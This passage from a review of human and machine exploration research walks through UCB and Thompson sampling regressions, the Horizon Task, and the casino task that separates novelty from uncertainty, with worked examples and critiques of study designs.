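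where $\tau^2$ is the outcome noise. If a risky machine pays 8 on the first try, α is 100/116 = 0.86, so $Q$ rises to 6.9 and σ falls to 3.7. After four tries σ is 2.0. A safe machine has practically no outcome noise, so one try reveals its payoff and brings σ down to zero.

To look for the two traces, the experimenter plots the probability of choosing machine 1 against the difference between the machines' expected values. This gives an S-shaped choice curve.

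In a risky-safe (RS) game, machine 1 is usually the more uncertain one, and in a safe-risky (SR) game, machine 2 is. Total uncertainty is the same on average because both games contain one risky and one safe machine. An agent with an uncertainty bonus prefers the risky machine when the expected values are equal, so its curve shifts in opposite directions in RS and SR games. A preference for the left-hand machine would shift both curves the same way, so it would not affect the difference between them.

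In risky-risky (RR) and safe-safe (SS) games, the two machines are equally uncertain on average, but total uncertainty is high in RR games and low in SS games. A Thompson sampler's draws vary widely in RR games, so the machine with the lower expected value often gets the higher draw, and the choice curve is flatter than in SS games. An uncertainty bonus doesn't flatten the curve, because equally uncertain machines get equal bonuses.

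These contrasts hold only on average. Before the first choice, σ is 10 for every machine, risky or safe. If a player tries the risky machine first in an RS game, its σ falls to 3.7, and the untried safe machine, still at 10, is now the more uncertain one. Analyzing each choice using the beliefs at that moment avoids this problem.

### From two choice rules to one regression

Such an analysis needs three quantities:

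$$V=Q_1-Q_2,\qquad RU=\sigma_1-\sigma_2,\qquad TU=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

$V$ is the difference in expected value, $RU$ the relative uncertainty and $TU$ the total uncertainty.

Thompson sampling draws one value from each belief and picks the machine with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean $V$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2=TU^2$. The agent picks machine 1 when this difference is above zero, so

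$$P(1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{V}{TU}\right),$$

where Φ($x$) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. When $TU$ is large, the same difference in value moves the probability less.

A UCB agent compares $Q_1+k\sigma_1$ with $Q_2+k\sigma_2$, so it picks machine 1 whenever $V+k\,RU$ is above zero. This rule has no randomness and can't describe a player who sometimes chooses differently in the same situation. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, therefore assume that normally distributed noise disturbs the values. If the noise in the comparison has standard deviation $s$, then

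$$P(1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{V+k\,RU}{s}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s}V+\frac{k}{s}RU\right).$$

Putting the terms from both rules into one formula gives a probit regression, which is a regression that uses Φ to turn a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(1)=\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2RU+w_3\frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

Tomov and colleagues describe this regression as the exact form of the simplest hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling. But an agent that drew a sample for each machine and added a bonus would follow Φ(($V+k\,RU$)/$TU$), in which total uncertainty divides the bonus too. It's safer to treat the regression as a way to measure both influences at once than as the rule a player uses.

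### What the regression found in people

The choice curves shifted as a UCB bonus predicts. Players leaned towards the risky machine in both RS and SR games, and the two curves differed by far more than chance would explain (p = 0.000005). The evidence for the flatter curve was weak, because although the slope was lower in RR than in SS games, a difference at least that large would arise in about 7% of experiments even if total uncertainty had no effect (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues put this down to their small sample. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras had 116 people play a nearly identical online version and found a clear effect on the slope (p < 0.001).

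The choice-by-choice regression gave weights of $w_1$ = 0.166, $w_2$ = 0.175 and $w_3$ = 0.005, all reliably above zero. In the UCB formula, the first two weights imply a noise $s$ of 1/0.166, or about 6 points, and a bonus $k$ of 0.175/0.166, or about 1.05. Each extra point of standard deviation therefore attracted players about as much as one extra point of expected payoff.

Suppose machine 1 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and machine 2 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Then $V$ = −1, $RU$ = 3 and $TU$ = √17 = 4.12, so

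$$P(1)=\Phi(-0.166+0.525-0.001)=\Phi(0.358)=0.64.$$

The player chooses the machine with the lower expected value about 64% of the time. Without the $RU$ term, the probability would be Φ(−0.167), or 43%.

The third term hardly matters in this example, but despite the small $w_3$, it matters a lot in an SS game once a player has tried both machines. Tomov and colleagues gave safe machines an outcome noise of 0.00001 to keep the belief calculation from breaking down. $TU$ is then about 0.0045 at most, and the third term adds at least 1.1 × $V$, nearly seven times as much as the first term. In most other situations, $TU$ is at least a few points and the third term adds almost nothing. So $w_3$ mostly reflects how much more consistently people choose when they know both payoffs for certain. Its size depends on that arbitrary noise value, so comparing it with $w_2$ is meaningless.

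The results do not suggest that people are pure Thompson samplers either. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared regressions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rises with poor fit and with the number of weights, so lower is better. The Thompson term, $V/TU$, scored 17,262 alone, worse than $V$ alone at 13,493. Adding $RU$ to $V$ lowered the score to 12,874, and adding $V/TU$ to both lowered it further to 12,689.

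Players may also prefer the risky machine for a reason unrelated to exploration: the letter R means more outcome noise, and some players may enjoy a gamble. Tomov and colleagues point out that most research on risk finds the opposite preference, but they did not set out to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their payment scheme may even have encouraged gambling. Players received the points from one randomly drawn choice in dollars, with negative amounts rounded up to $1. If the draw fell on a safe machine that always paid −2, the player would receive $1, but a risky machine with the same mean would pay about $1.48 on average. The payment scheme can't fully explain the preference, since Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found the same shift in people whose instructions mentioned only points. A better test would add a term for the letter R to the regression. The standard deviation of the belief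 falls from 10 to 2.0 over four tries of a risky machine while the outcome noise stays the same, so this term could pick up a taste for gambling.

The flatter curve is ambiguous too. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras note that players may learn less well in RR games than in SS games. Players whose estimates are often wrong will make choices that follow the ideal learner's $V$ less closely, even if they always take the machine they think is better.

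Tomov and colleagues also used brain scans to get some access to internal states. Activity in one region of the right prefrontal cortex tracked relative uncertainty, and activity in another tracked total uncertainty. They looked there because an earlier study had reported the same regions, and the signal for relative uncertainty was not significant after correction for searching the whole brain. They then estimated each player's uncertainty from the brain activity and added it to the regression. The estimate of total uncertainty improved the predictions of choices, lowering the BIC from 6,410 to 6,359, but the estimate of relative uncertainty lowered it only to 6,407.

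### Running the regression on agents with known rules

An auditor can check the regression by applying it to programs whose rules are in plain view. If the auditor computes the same beliefs as the program, the derivation above gives the weights it should return:

| Agent | $w_1$ (value) | $w_2$ (relative uncertainty) | $w_3$ (value / total uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature $T$ | about 0.6/$T$ | 0 | 0 |
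| UCB with bonus $k$ and noise $s$ | 1/$s$ | $k$/$s$ | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The softmax value is approximate because softmax uses a slightly different S-shaped curve. For a UCB agent without noise, the fitted weights have no finite values, because larger weights always fit its choices better. Only the ratio $w_2/w_1$ is informative. Tomov and colleagues count any agent with $w_2 = 0$ as a pure Thompson sampler, but by the derivation $w_1$ must also be zero.

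They tested the regression by simulating 1,000 sets of choices from the three-term formula, with random weights, on the machines that their players had faced. The recovered weights correlated almost perfectly with the true ones (r > 0.99), and errors in estimating one weight did not carry over to the others. This check is necessary but lenient, because the simulated weights had a standard deviation of about 3.2, many times larger than the 0.166 and 0.175 found in people, so it shows little about precision in the human range. It is also lenient because every simulated agent followed the regression's formula and held the beliefs that the regression assumes.

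An agent with different beliefs can mislead the regression completely. Consider a program with no bonus whose starting estimate for every machine is 10 instead of 0. As it learns, the head start shrinks in proportion to the variance of the belief, so its estimate exceeds the auditor's by

$$\frac{10}{100}\,\sigma^2.$$

The excess is 10 points for an untried machine, 1.4 after one try of a risky machine and zero after one try of a safe one, which equals a bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance. The regression would return a positive $w_2$, and no choices in this task could distinguish the optimistic program from one with accurate starting estimates and that bonus. The auditor would have to find the starting estimate in the code or change the task, for example by drawing the machines' averages from a wider range and giving the program that range. If the variance of the averages rose from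 100 to 400, the optimistic program's excess for an untried machine would be only 0.025 points per unit of variance, while a fixed bonus would stay at 0.1.

### Changing the number of choices left

The regression uses the same $w_2$ for all ten choices in a game, although the exact value of exploring falls to zero by the last choice. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with the Horizon Task, which varies the horizon while holding the evidence constant.

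The player again chooses between two slot machines. Payoffs range from 1 to 100 points and vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other machine's average differs by 4 to 30 points. In the first four rounds of each game, the player must take the machine that the screen indicates. These rounds show the player either one payoff from one machine and three from the other (an unequal game) or two from each (an equal game). The player then makes either one free choice or six.

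The forced choices let the experimenter control how much the player knows about each machine. Without them, as in most bandits, the player would take the better-looking machine more often, so the machine with the lower expected value would also tend to be the more uncertain one. The analysis focuses on the first free choice, when the player has seen the same amount of evidence in short and long games.

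*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* describes two measures that don't require a model. In unequal games, directed exploration is the increase, from short to long games, in how often players choose the machine they have seen only once. In equal games, where neither machine offers more information, random exploration is the increase, from short to long games, in how often they choose the machine with the lower average. The experiment used magnetic stimulation to inhibit part of the right prefrontal cortex. According to Tomov and colleagues, who found their signal for relative uncertainty in the same area, this reduced directed but not random exploration. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with brain activity, because the experimenters changed the activity and observed a change in choices.

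The usual model for the task is a logistic regression:

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R+A\,\Delta I+B}{\eta}\right)}.$$

$\Delta R$ is the difference between the average payoffs seen so far. $\Delta I$ is 1 if machine $a$ has been seen less often, −1 if the other machine has, and 0 in equal games. $A$ is the information bonus in points, $B$ is a preference for one side of the screen, and η is the decision noise. Suppose the machine seen once gave 50 points and the other averaged 54. With η = 4 and no side preference, a player picks the machine seen once 27% of the time without a bonus and 62% of the time with a bonus of 6 points. In an equal game where the averages differ by 6 points, doubling η from 4 to 8 raises the share of choices for the machine with the lower average from 18% to 32%.

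*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that, in people, a longer horizon both moves the point of indifference between the machines and flattens the choice curve. But the machine players have seen less is also less familiar, so part of the information bonus could be a liking for novelty.

The two tasks define "random exploration" differently. In the safe-risky task, the term means randomness that rises with total uncertainty, and Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras reserve it for that. In the Horizon Task, it means randomness that rises with the number of choices left. A plain Thompson sampler shows only the first kind, because its beliefs at the first free choice, and therefore its draws, don't depend on how long the game will last. Similarly, a UCB agent with a fixed bonus has a positive $w_2$ in the safe-risky task but shows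 no directed exploration in the Horizon Task. An auditor who applies these measures to another kind of agent, as researchers have done with language models, needs to specify which task each label comes from.

### Whether unexplained choices are random

Decision noise in the logistic model includes everything the model fails to predict. If players in long games follow a complicated rule that the model can't express, η will rise even though their choices aren't random. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tested this possibility on combined data from 1,392 people and 169,376 games. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice, reasoning that a flexible model would find any hidden rule and predict long games nearly as well as short ones.

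By one measure the networks did much better than the logistic model. McFadden's pseudo-R² is 0 for a model that only knows how often people choose each side and approaches 1 as predictions become certain and correct. The logistic model reached 0.217 on games held out of the fitting, and networks that knew which player was choosing reached between 0.312 and 0.385. The gain in the percentage of choices predicted correctly was smaller:

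| What the models used | Logistic: short games | Logistic: long games | Networks: short games | Networks: long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current game, all players pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and player's identity | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Each player's first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Current game and player's earlier games | – | – | 78.4% | 73.0% |

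Long games were harder to predict than short ones in every comparison. With data from all players pooled, the networks only matched the logistic model. When the networks were also given the player's identity, their predictions improved by about two percentage points in both kinds of game, so the gap between long and short games stayed at six points. If the logistic model had been missing a rule that people use mainly in long games, the networks should have improved more in those games.

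In first games, the gap is narrower for the networks (it shrank from 11.3 to 7.5 points) because their predictions were worse than the logistic model's, especially in short games. With one game per person, the networks had little to learn from, and the test set contained only about 140 games. Luo and colleagues take the narrower gap as a sign that the networks recovered some hidden structure, but the figures don't support that reading.

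The study makes it unlikely that the logistic model's simplicity accounts for all the extra noise in long games, but it can't show that the rest is random. If an agent really picks the left machine with probability 0.75, no model can predict its choices more than 75% of the time. But a model can also reach only 75% on an agent that follows a strict rule, if the model lacks one of the rule's inputs. Luo and colleagues list several inputs they did not have, including where players were looking, small movements, attention, arousal and boredom. They concede in their discussion that the remaining gap does not by itself establish irreducible randomness, which is a more careful position than their title suggests.

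They also followed the six free choices within long games and found that later choices were easier to predict. This would happen if players became less random as the horizon shortened, but also if they had learned which machine was better. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game. However, the network in this analysis received only the four forced rounds and its own earlier predictions, so it lacked the payoffs that the player had seen since.

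A more direct test is to repeat the same game. If a player chooses the left machine with probability $p$ each time, independently, two choices in identical games agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If a player chooses between two options at random, picking one with probability $p$ = 0.7, their choices in two identical games match 58% of the time. A player who follows a fixed rule based only on the current game makes the same choice every time. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that hid repeated games in the Horizon Task. Some of the variability was consistent across repetitions, but much of it wasn't. Luo and colleagues object that a person reaches the second game with different recent experience and perhaps a different strategy, which could also make the choices differ.

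When the agent is a program, an auditor can often remove this objection by restoring the program to exactly the same state before each repetition. The auditor can also control the source of chance, because a softmax agent on a computer usually takes its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who has the seed can fully predict the agent's choices, even though they look random to everyone else. A useful test of such an agent is therefore to change only the seed and see whether its choices change.

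### Whether people seek or avoid uncertainty

In both tasks, people were drawn to uncertain options, but other experiments have found the opposite. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts studied 62 people choosing among six machines whose odds changed without warning. Players could win or lose one Swiss franc on the three blue machines and two francs on the three red ones, whose odds changed more often. They avoided the machines they knew least about but were attracted to machines whose odds had probably just changed. For 82% of players, a model that combined the two tendencies fitted better than one with only the attraction to change.

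In simulations of this task, agents that avoided uncertain machines earned more than agents that sought them out, and agents that also pursued machines whose odds had probably changed earned the most. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that earlier studies found that players sought uncertainty partly because they had little money to lose by exploring, so their curiosity outweighed their caution. The odds in those studies were also stable, so information stayed useful for longer.

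A player who habitually repeats earlier choices will mostly choose familiar options, which can look like avoiding uncertainty. A regression without a term for repetition will give that player a lower weight on uncertainty, perhaps even a negative one. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts report that avoidance persisted in their data when they accounted for repetition. Mental effort may also explain avoidance. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* starts from the hypothesis that people avoid uncertainty when it becomes too complicated to work out what to explore.

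Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define exploration. In the Horizon Task, directed exploration is the change in a person's information bonus between short and long games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the short games serve as a baseline for each person's general attitude to ambiguity. Someone with an information bonus of −5 points in short games and −1 in long games therefore counts as a directed explorer, although they avoid the uncertain machine in both. A regression that fitted one weight to all their choices would describe them as avoiding uncertainty.

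Paunov, L’Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, found that people have stable individual preferences, ranging from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it. These preferences can cancel out in the group average. If half of a group had a $w_2$ of 0.175 and the other half −0.175, the average would be zero, and an auditor who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that uncertainty influenced no one. The study also found that uncertainty influenced choices indirectly. When it was high, people relied more on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice or switching after a loss. A regression with only the three terms above omits these habits, so their effects would distort its weights or be mistaken for noise.

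## The casino task: separating novelty from uncertainty

In most bandit tasks, a new option is also an untried one, so its novelty and uncertainty both fall as the player samples it. Regression therefore cannot separate their effects on the player's choices.

In *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) made an option uncertain again without making it new. Their players visit a series of casinos in which some slot machines keep reappearing, but with new odds in each one. *Neuron* published the final version of the paper in 2022 as *Novelty and uncertainty regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*.

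### Familiar machines with new odds

Thirty-two adults played the game in a brain scanner. They visited 20 casinos and made 18 to 23 choices in each. On every trial they saw two machines, picked one, and won either $1 or nothing. At the end, the experimenters drew one casino at random and paid out what the player had won there.

Each casino had five machines, three familiar from earlier casinos and two new. Each machine's chance of winning was between 20% and 80% and stayed the same throughout a casino. Players started with three machines, and the task later added one new and one familiar machine. If players had to choose between these two added machines before trying either, the machines had the same expected value and uncertainty and differed only in novelty.

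The design works only if players recognise the old machines but disregard their old odds. In a test after the game, players distinguished old machines from ones they had never seen with 89% accuracy. They also seem to have disregarded the old odds, because a model that carried values over from earlier casinos predicted their choices less well than one that reset the values in each casino.

For each machine, Cockburn and colleagues computed expected value and uncertainty as the mean and variance of the Beta belief, counting only wins and losses in the current casino. They measured novelty, as Nussenbaum and colleagues later did, as the variance of Beta(exposures + 1, 1), where exposures is the number of times the machine had appeared on the screen since the experiment began.

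The table gives the three quantities for different machines:

| Machine | Expected value | Uncertainty | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Seen 20 times, untried in this casino | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| Seen 24 times, 3 wins in 4 tries in this casino | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| New in this casino, shown 5 times, never chosen | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.015 |
| New in this casino, shown once, chosen and won | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

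The fourth row shows a second way novelty and uncertainty differ. Each time a machine appears, its novelty falls even if the player doesn't choose it, but its uncertainty falls only if the player does.

### How preferences changed during a casino

When two machines had about the same expected value, players leaned towards novelty and away from uncertainty. The fitted coefficients correspond to choosing a new machine over a familiar one about 60% of the time, and the more uncertain of two familiar machines about 44% of the time.

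Cockburn and colleagues then put all three quantities into one logistic regression and let their weights change with the trial number $t$. Apart from an intercept and a term for $t$ alone, the log-odds of choosing the left machine were

$$(\beta_V+\beta_{V:t}\,t)\,\Delta V+(\beta_U+\beta_{U:t}\,t)\,\Delta U+(\beta_N+\beta_{N:t}\,t)\,\Delta N,$$

where $\Delta V$, $\Delta U$ and $\Delta N$ are the differences between the left and right machines in expected value, uncertainty and novelty. This is the additive formula from the start, with weights that can drift. A replication in Toronto, with 79 people and six casinos each, showed the same drift in uncertainty and novelty, though it was weaker:

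| | Weight at the start | Change with trial number | Change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.43 | −0.62 | – |
| Uncertainty | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| Novelty | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Cockburn and colleagues don't state the scale of the trial number. If it ran from 0 on the first trial to 1 on the last, the weights at the end of a casino would be 0.81 for expected value, −0.41 for uncertainty and 0.58 for novelty. They must also have rescaled the differences, because a raw difference in variance is at most 0.083, and a weight of −0.41 on it would hardly affect a choice. The weights therefore can't be compared with those from the safe-risky task.

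The average weight on uncertainty was near zero early in a casino because roughly half of the people sought uncertain machines and half avoided them. Adding uncertainty to the regression still improved its fit considerably.

Cockburn and colleagues point out that the declining interest in uncertain machines agrees with theory, but the exact value of exploring falls to zero and no lower. On the last choice, an agent that maximises reward would be indifferent between two machines with the same expected value, whereas people came to avoid the uncertain one. This avoidance needs another explanation, such as the fear of the unknown that Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts proposed.

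The growing preference for novelty is harder to explain, since a new machine is as uncertain as any machine can be and a player near the end has little use for information about it. Greater carelessness alone can't explain it, because that would have shrunk all three weights towards zero. Players also had no reason to think that new machines paid better, since first tries of new and familiar machines paid equally well.

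Cockburn and colleagues also considered boredom. They found that the taste for novelty grew with the trial number within a casino but not with the number of casinos visited, which makes it unlikely that people grew tired of the experiment over its 75 minutes. They could still have tired of the same few machines within each casino. Such boredom would start again about every four minutes and produce the growth in the table.

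### Why the fitted model is not a sum

Cockburn and colleagues' own explanation is that people never acquire a stronger taste for novelty. Instead, they come to dislike uncertainty, and this dislike doesn't apply to new machines. In their model, the utility of machine $i$ is

$$V_i=Q_i+F_i\,\omega_t\,\sigma_i^2.$$

$Q_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the belief about machine $i$. The weight $\omega_t$ changes linearly from the start of a casino to the end. The familiarity $F_i$ is 1 minus the machine's novelty, with novelty rescaled to be 1 for an unseen machine. Familiarity is therefore 0 for an unseen machine, and rises to 0.33 after one exposure and 0.98 after twenty. Uncertainty has no effect for unseen machines and counts more as a machine becomes familiar.

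The model also gives each new machine an optimistic initial value by starting the α of its belief above 1, which raises the belief's mean before the player tries the machine. It gives older outcomes less weight than recent ones to represent the player's forgetting, and a softmax turns the utilities into choices.

Suppose that α starts at 1.1 for new machines and that $\omega_t$ falls from 0 at the start of a casino to −1 at the end. Compare a new machine with one seen 20 times before, neither of them tried in this casino:

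| | New machine | Familiar machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the casino | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.024 |
| End, with the gate | 0.524 | 0.419 | 0.105 |
| End, without the gate | 0.443 | 0.417 | 0.027 |

With the gate, the preference for the new machine more than quadruples because the familiar machine's utility falls while the new machine's stays the same. Without the gate, the dislike of uncertainty lowers both utilities about equally, so the preference hardly changes.

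Writing $F_i$ as $1-n_i$, where $n_i$ is the rescaled novelty, shows why this is an interaction:

$$V_i=Q_i+\omega_t\sigma_i^2-\omega_t\,n_i\,\sigma_i^2.$$

The last term multiplies novelty by uncertainty, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other. An additive formula has separate terms for novelty and uncertainty but no product of the two.

In this task, however, a sum can nearly imitate the product. Every untried machine has a variance of about 1/12, so for these machines the last term is about $-\omega_t n_i/12$, which is the same as a separate novelty bonus whose weight grows as $\omega_t$ falls. The two accounts differ only for machines that the player has tried but that are still fairly new, and those machines don't stay new for long.

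Cockburn and colleagues compared the gated model with rivals that had no gate, including some whose weights on novelty and uncertainty could both drift. They estimated a 96% probability that the gated model best described more players than any rival they tested. They also favoured the gate because they knew of no theory or earlier evidence for a preference for novelty that grows towards the end of a task.

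A more decisive test needs a machine that is new but well understood, which the casinos never offered. An experimenter could show an unseen machine with a record of 50 wins in 100 plays and pair it with a familiar machine that has the same record. Both variances would be close to zero, so the gate would have almost nothing to block. The preference for the new machine should stay about as small at the end of a casino as at the start if the gated model is right, but should still grow if people come to value novelty more.

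### Two mechanisms behind the same choices

In the fitted model, the rest of the preference for novelty comes from an optimistic initial value. Alternatively, the player might add a novelty bonus when choosing, without changing the estimate of the machine's payoff. Cockburn and colleagues built a version of their model with such a bonus and examined whether they could distinguish the two explanations from players' choices.

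They fitted both versions to each player and had each fitted model play through that player's trials 100 times. They then fitted both versions to the simulated choices and checked how often the version that had produced the choices fit them better. It did only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The supplement to the preprint reports 53% for choices from the optimistic version and 57% for choices from the bonus version. Each simulated player made around 400 choices, so the failure isn't due to having too few trials.

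A small calculation shows why the two are so hard to separate. Suppose that an optimistic agent starts new machines with α = 1.5, which raises their mean from 0.5 to 0.6, and that another agent has accurate estimates but adds a bonus of 0.1 times the rescaled novelty. Leaving out the gate and forgetting, each mechanism adds this much to the machine's utility:

| What has happened to the new machine | Optimistic initial value | Novelty bonus |
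|---|---|---|
| It has just arrived | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Shown once, chosen and won | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Shown once, chosen and lost | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| Shown five times, never chosen | 0.100 | 0.018 |

The agents start out equal. After one try, the optimistic agent's advantage depends on the outcome, but its average over a win and a loss is 0.071, close to the other agent's 0.067. The agents differ clearly only in the last row, because optimism fades as the agent collects outcomes, while the bonus fades as the agent sees the machine more often. In ordinary play, an agent that favors new machines soon tries them, so the situation in the last row rarely arises.

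An experimenter can create this situation by repeatedly showing a new machine beside an obviously better one, so that the player sees the new machine but doesn't choose it, and then pairing it with an untried familiar machine. The optimistic agent would still prefer the new machine, while the other agent would be nearly indifferent. This assumes that the optimistic agent sets its estimate for a machine when the machine first appears, not when the agent first considers choosing it.

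The 54% is therefore specific to this task and these players. Their preference for novelty was also weak. The 95% confidence interval for the average novelty parameter ran from 0.04 to 0.14, and adding its midpoint to α would raise a new machine's initial value only from 0.50 to about 0.52. A stronger preference might be easier to detect. To find out whether a task can separate two mechanisms, an auditor should repeat the simulation with that task and plausible settings for the agent being audited.

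An auditor who sees only the agent's choices in a task like this one can measure how strongly it prefers new options, but can't tell whether it estimates higher rewards for them or adds a separate bonus when choosing. The difference matters if anyone uses the agent's estimates for something else. For example, a shop might let a program choose which products to display and also use its estimates to forecast sales. A program with inflated estimates would forecast too many sales for every new product, whereas one with a separate bonus could forecast accurately. An engineer can also switch off a bonus at any moment, but an inflated estimate stays until the program has tried the product or someone resets the estimate.

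### What the brain scans added

The two mechanisms differ in what the player expects, so they also differ in how surprising an outcome is. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. A player who expects 0.6 from a new machine has an error of +0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. A player who expects 0.5 and adds a bonus when choosing has errors of +0.5 and −0.5. The two players could make identical choices and still react differently to the results.

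Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, is known to correlate with prediction errors. Cockburn and colleagues split their model's prediction error into an ordinary part and an extra part that comes from optimism about new machines. Activity in the right ventral striatum correlated with both parts.

The researchers also compared the two mechanisms voxel by voxel (a voxel is one small cube of the scanned image) in the ventral striatum and in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in valuing options. The optimistic version explained activity better in 778 voxels, and the bonus version in 94. These counts overstate the evidence because the researchers had smoothed the images over 8 millimetres, and each voxel was only 2.5 millimetres wide, so neighbouring voxels shared much of their signal. Both versions' predictions also correlated with activity in largely the same places.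 The scans are evidence for the optimistic version, but weaker evidence than reading an estimate directly from a program would be.

The gate could work in two ways. People might compute the value of resolving uncertainty for a new machine but choose before they can use it, or they might never compute it. Both lead to the same choices, but the scans suggest that novelty interferes with the computation itself. In the medial prefrontal cortex, 80 voxels fitted a signal that was weaker for new machines, and none fitted a signal of full strength.

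Brain activity also differed between choosing a new machine and other kinds of exploration. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, the area whose inhibition reduced directed exploration in the Horizon Task, rose when players chose the more uncertain machine or the one with the lower expected value, but fell when they chose a new one. Cockburn and colleagues conclude that the brain treats choosing a new option as choosing the one that looks best, which is what an inflated value estimate would produce.

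### Other tests of the novelty preference

An earlier experiment separated novelty from uncertainty by showing people some of the pictures in advance. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) had 15 adults choose among four landscape photographs that paid one pound or nothing. As in Averbeck's task, new options periodically replaced old ones. Half of the photographs were familiar from a separate session without rewards, so people had not seen them win or lose before they appeared as options. This avoids the worry about values carried over from earlier casinos.

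Wittmann and colleagues fitted one initial value for unseen photographs and another for familiar ones. The averages were 0.41 and 0.37 pounds, so novelty was worth about four pence. They suggest that the brain uses novelty as a stand-in for uncertainty, because unfamiliar things in nature are usually uncertain. They also found that the ventral striatum responded to the extra optimism about unseen photographs, a result Cockburn and colleagues later replicated. But Wittmann and colleagues compared their optimistic model only with one that had no novelty preference. A separate novelty bonus would probably have improved the fit to the choices as well.

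Nussenbaum and colleagues gave a shorter version of the casino task to 122 people aged 8 to 27. Creatures hid coins in three places, one of them new, and each new creature had its own favourite hiding places. When two places had nearly the same expected value, the age groups chose as follows:

| Age group | Chose the newer place | Chose the more uncertain place |
|---|---|---|
| Children (8–12) | 59.1% | 52.7% |
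| Adolescents (13–17) | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults (18–27) | 58.3% | 41.9% |

The preference for novelty was the same at every age, but the aversion to uncertainty increased with age. This is good evidence that the two are separate influences.

Uncertainty had no significant effect on children's choices, but children took longer to respond when they picked a more uncertain place, even after allowing for how far into the round they were. They seem to have registered the uncertainty without acting on it, so an auditor can't conclude from a weight of zero in a choice regression that the agent lacks the information.

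Nussenbaum and colleagues also found that the gated model fitted adolescents and adults best. For children, a plain novelty preference did better, but only with a probability of 62%, against 38% for the gate. The agreement with the casino study is not fully independent, because Cockburn and John O'Doherty worked on both. In simulations, Nussenbaum and colleagues could tell gated models from ungated ones, but not a gate alone from a gate combined with an optimistic initial value. The gate by itself makes new options more attractive to anyone who dislikes uncertainty. The team's choice data therefore support the gate in adults but can't show whether adults are also optimistic about new options.

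In the apple-picking task, Dubois and colleagues found that players chose the novel tree more often with six picks left than with one, whereas casino players liked new machines more as the end approached. These results may not conflict, because the two studies use "novel" differently. Dubois and colleagues call a tree novel if the player has seen none of its apples, which also makes it the most uncertain tree on the screen. The increase with more picks left could therefore reflect the ordinary value of exploring an uncertain option.

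Their idea of novelty as a heuristic that takes little computation still makes sense under that reading. An agent that follows a UCB rule must track a mean and a variance for every tree, or six numbers for three trees. An agent with a novelty bonus only has to notice which tree has shown no apples. The best model of the apple-picking data already had the novelty bonus, and adding a full uncertainty bonus did not improve its predictions. The heuristic works well if new options are the main source of uncertainty, but it would give no bonus to a familiar machine whose odds have just been reset.

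Dubois and colleagues also gave some players amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors. The drug had no detectable effect on choices of the novel tree. Wittmann and colleagues had attributed the novelty bonus to dopamine, so this result is weak evidence against their account. But each drug group had only about 20 people, and the tree was novel only in that players had not yet seen any apples from it.

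Modirshanechi and colleagues found that, in a larger environment, distraction by novelty depended partly on the hope of a better reward. Their 57 participants moved between images to find one of three rewards, worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and had to find a reward five times. Some people who had found the 4-franc reward still wandered into the part of the environment with the most unfamiliar images, even though they knew that no better reward existed. Those who had found only the 2-franc reward wandered more. The researchers modelled this behaviour with two separate learning systems, one for money and one for novelty, instead of a single inflated estimate.

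### Programs discovered from monkeys' choices

All of these comparisons are limited to models that somebody thought of. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to find more candidates. In its method, DataDIVER, a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs that predict an animal's next choice. The search first keeps the programs that predict best, then looks for simpler ones that predict almost as well. The researchers used half of the animals for the search and tested the resulting programs on the other half.

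One of their datasets came from monkeys playing the three-option bandit in which new pictures replace old ones. The best handcrafted model gave each new picture an optimistic initial value. Eight of the nine simplified programs did better by keeping, for each picture, both an average of its past rewards and a separate "novelty trace" that fades by itself.

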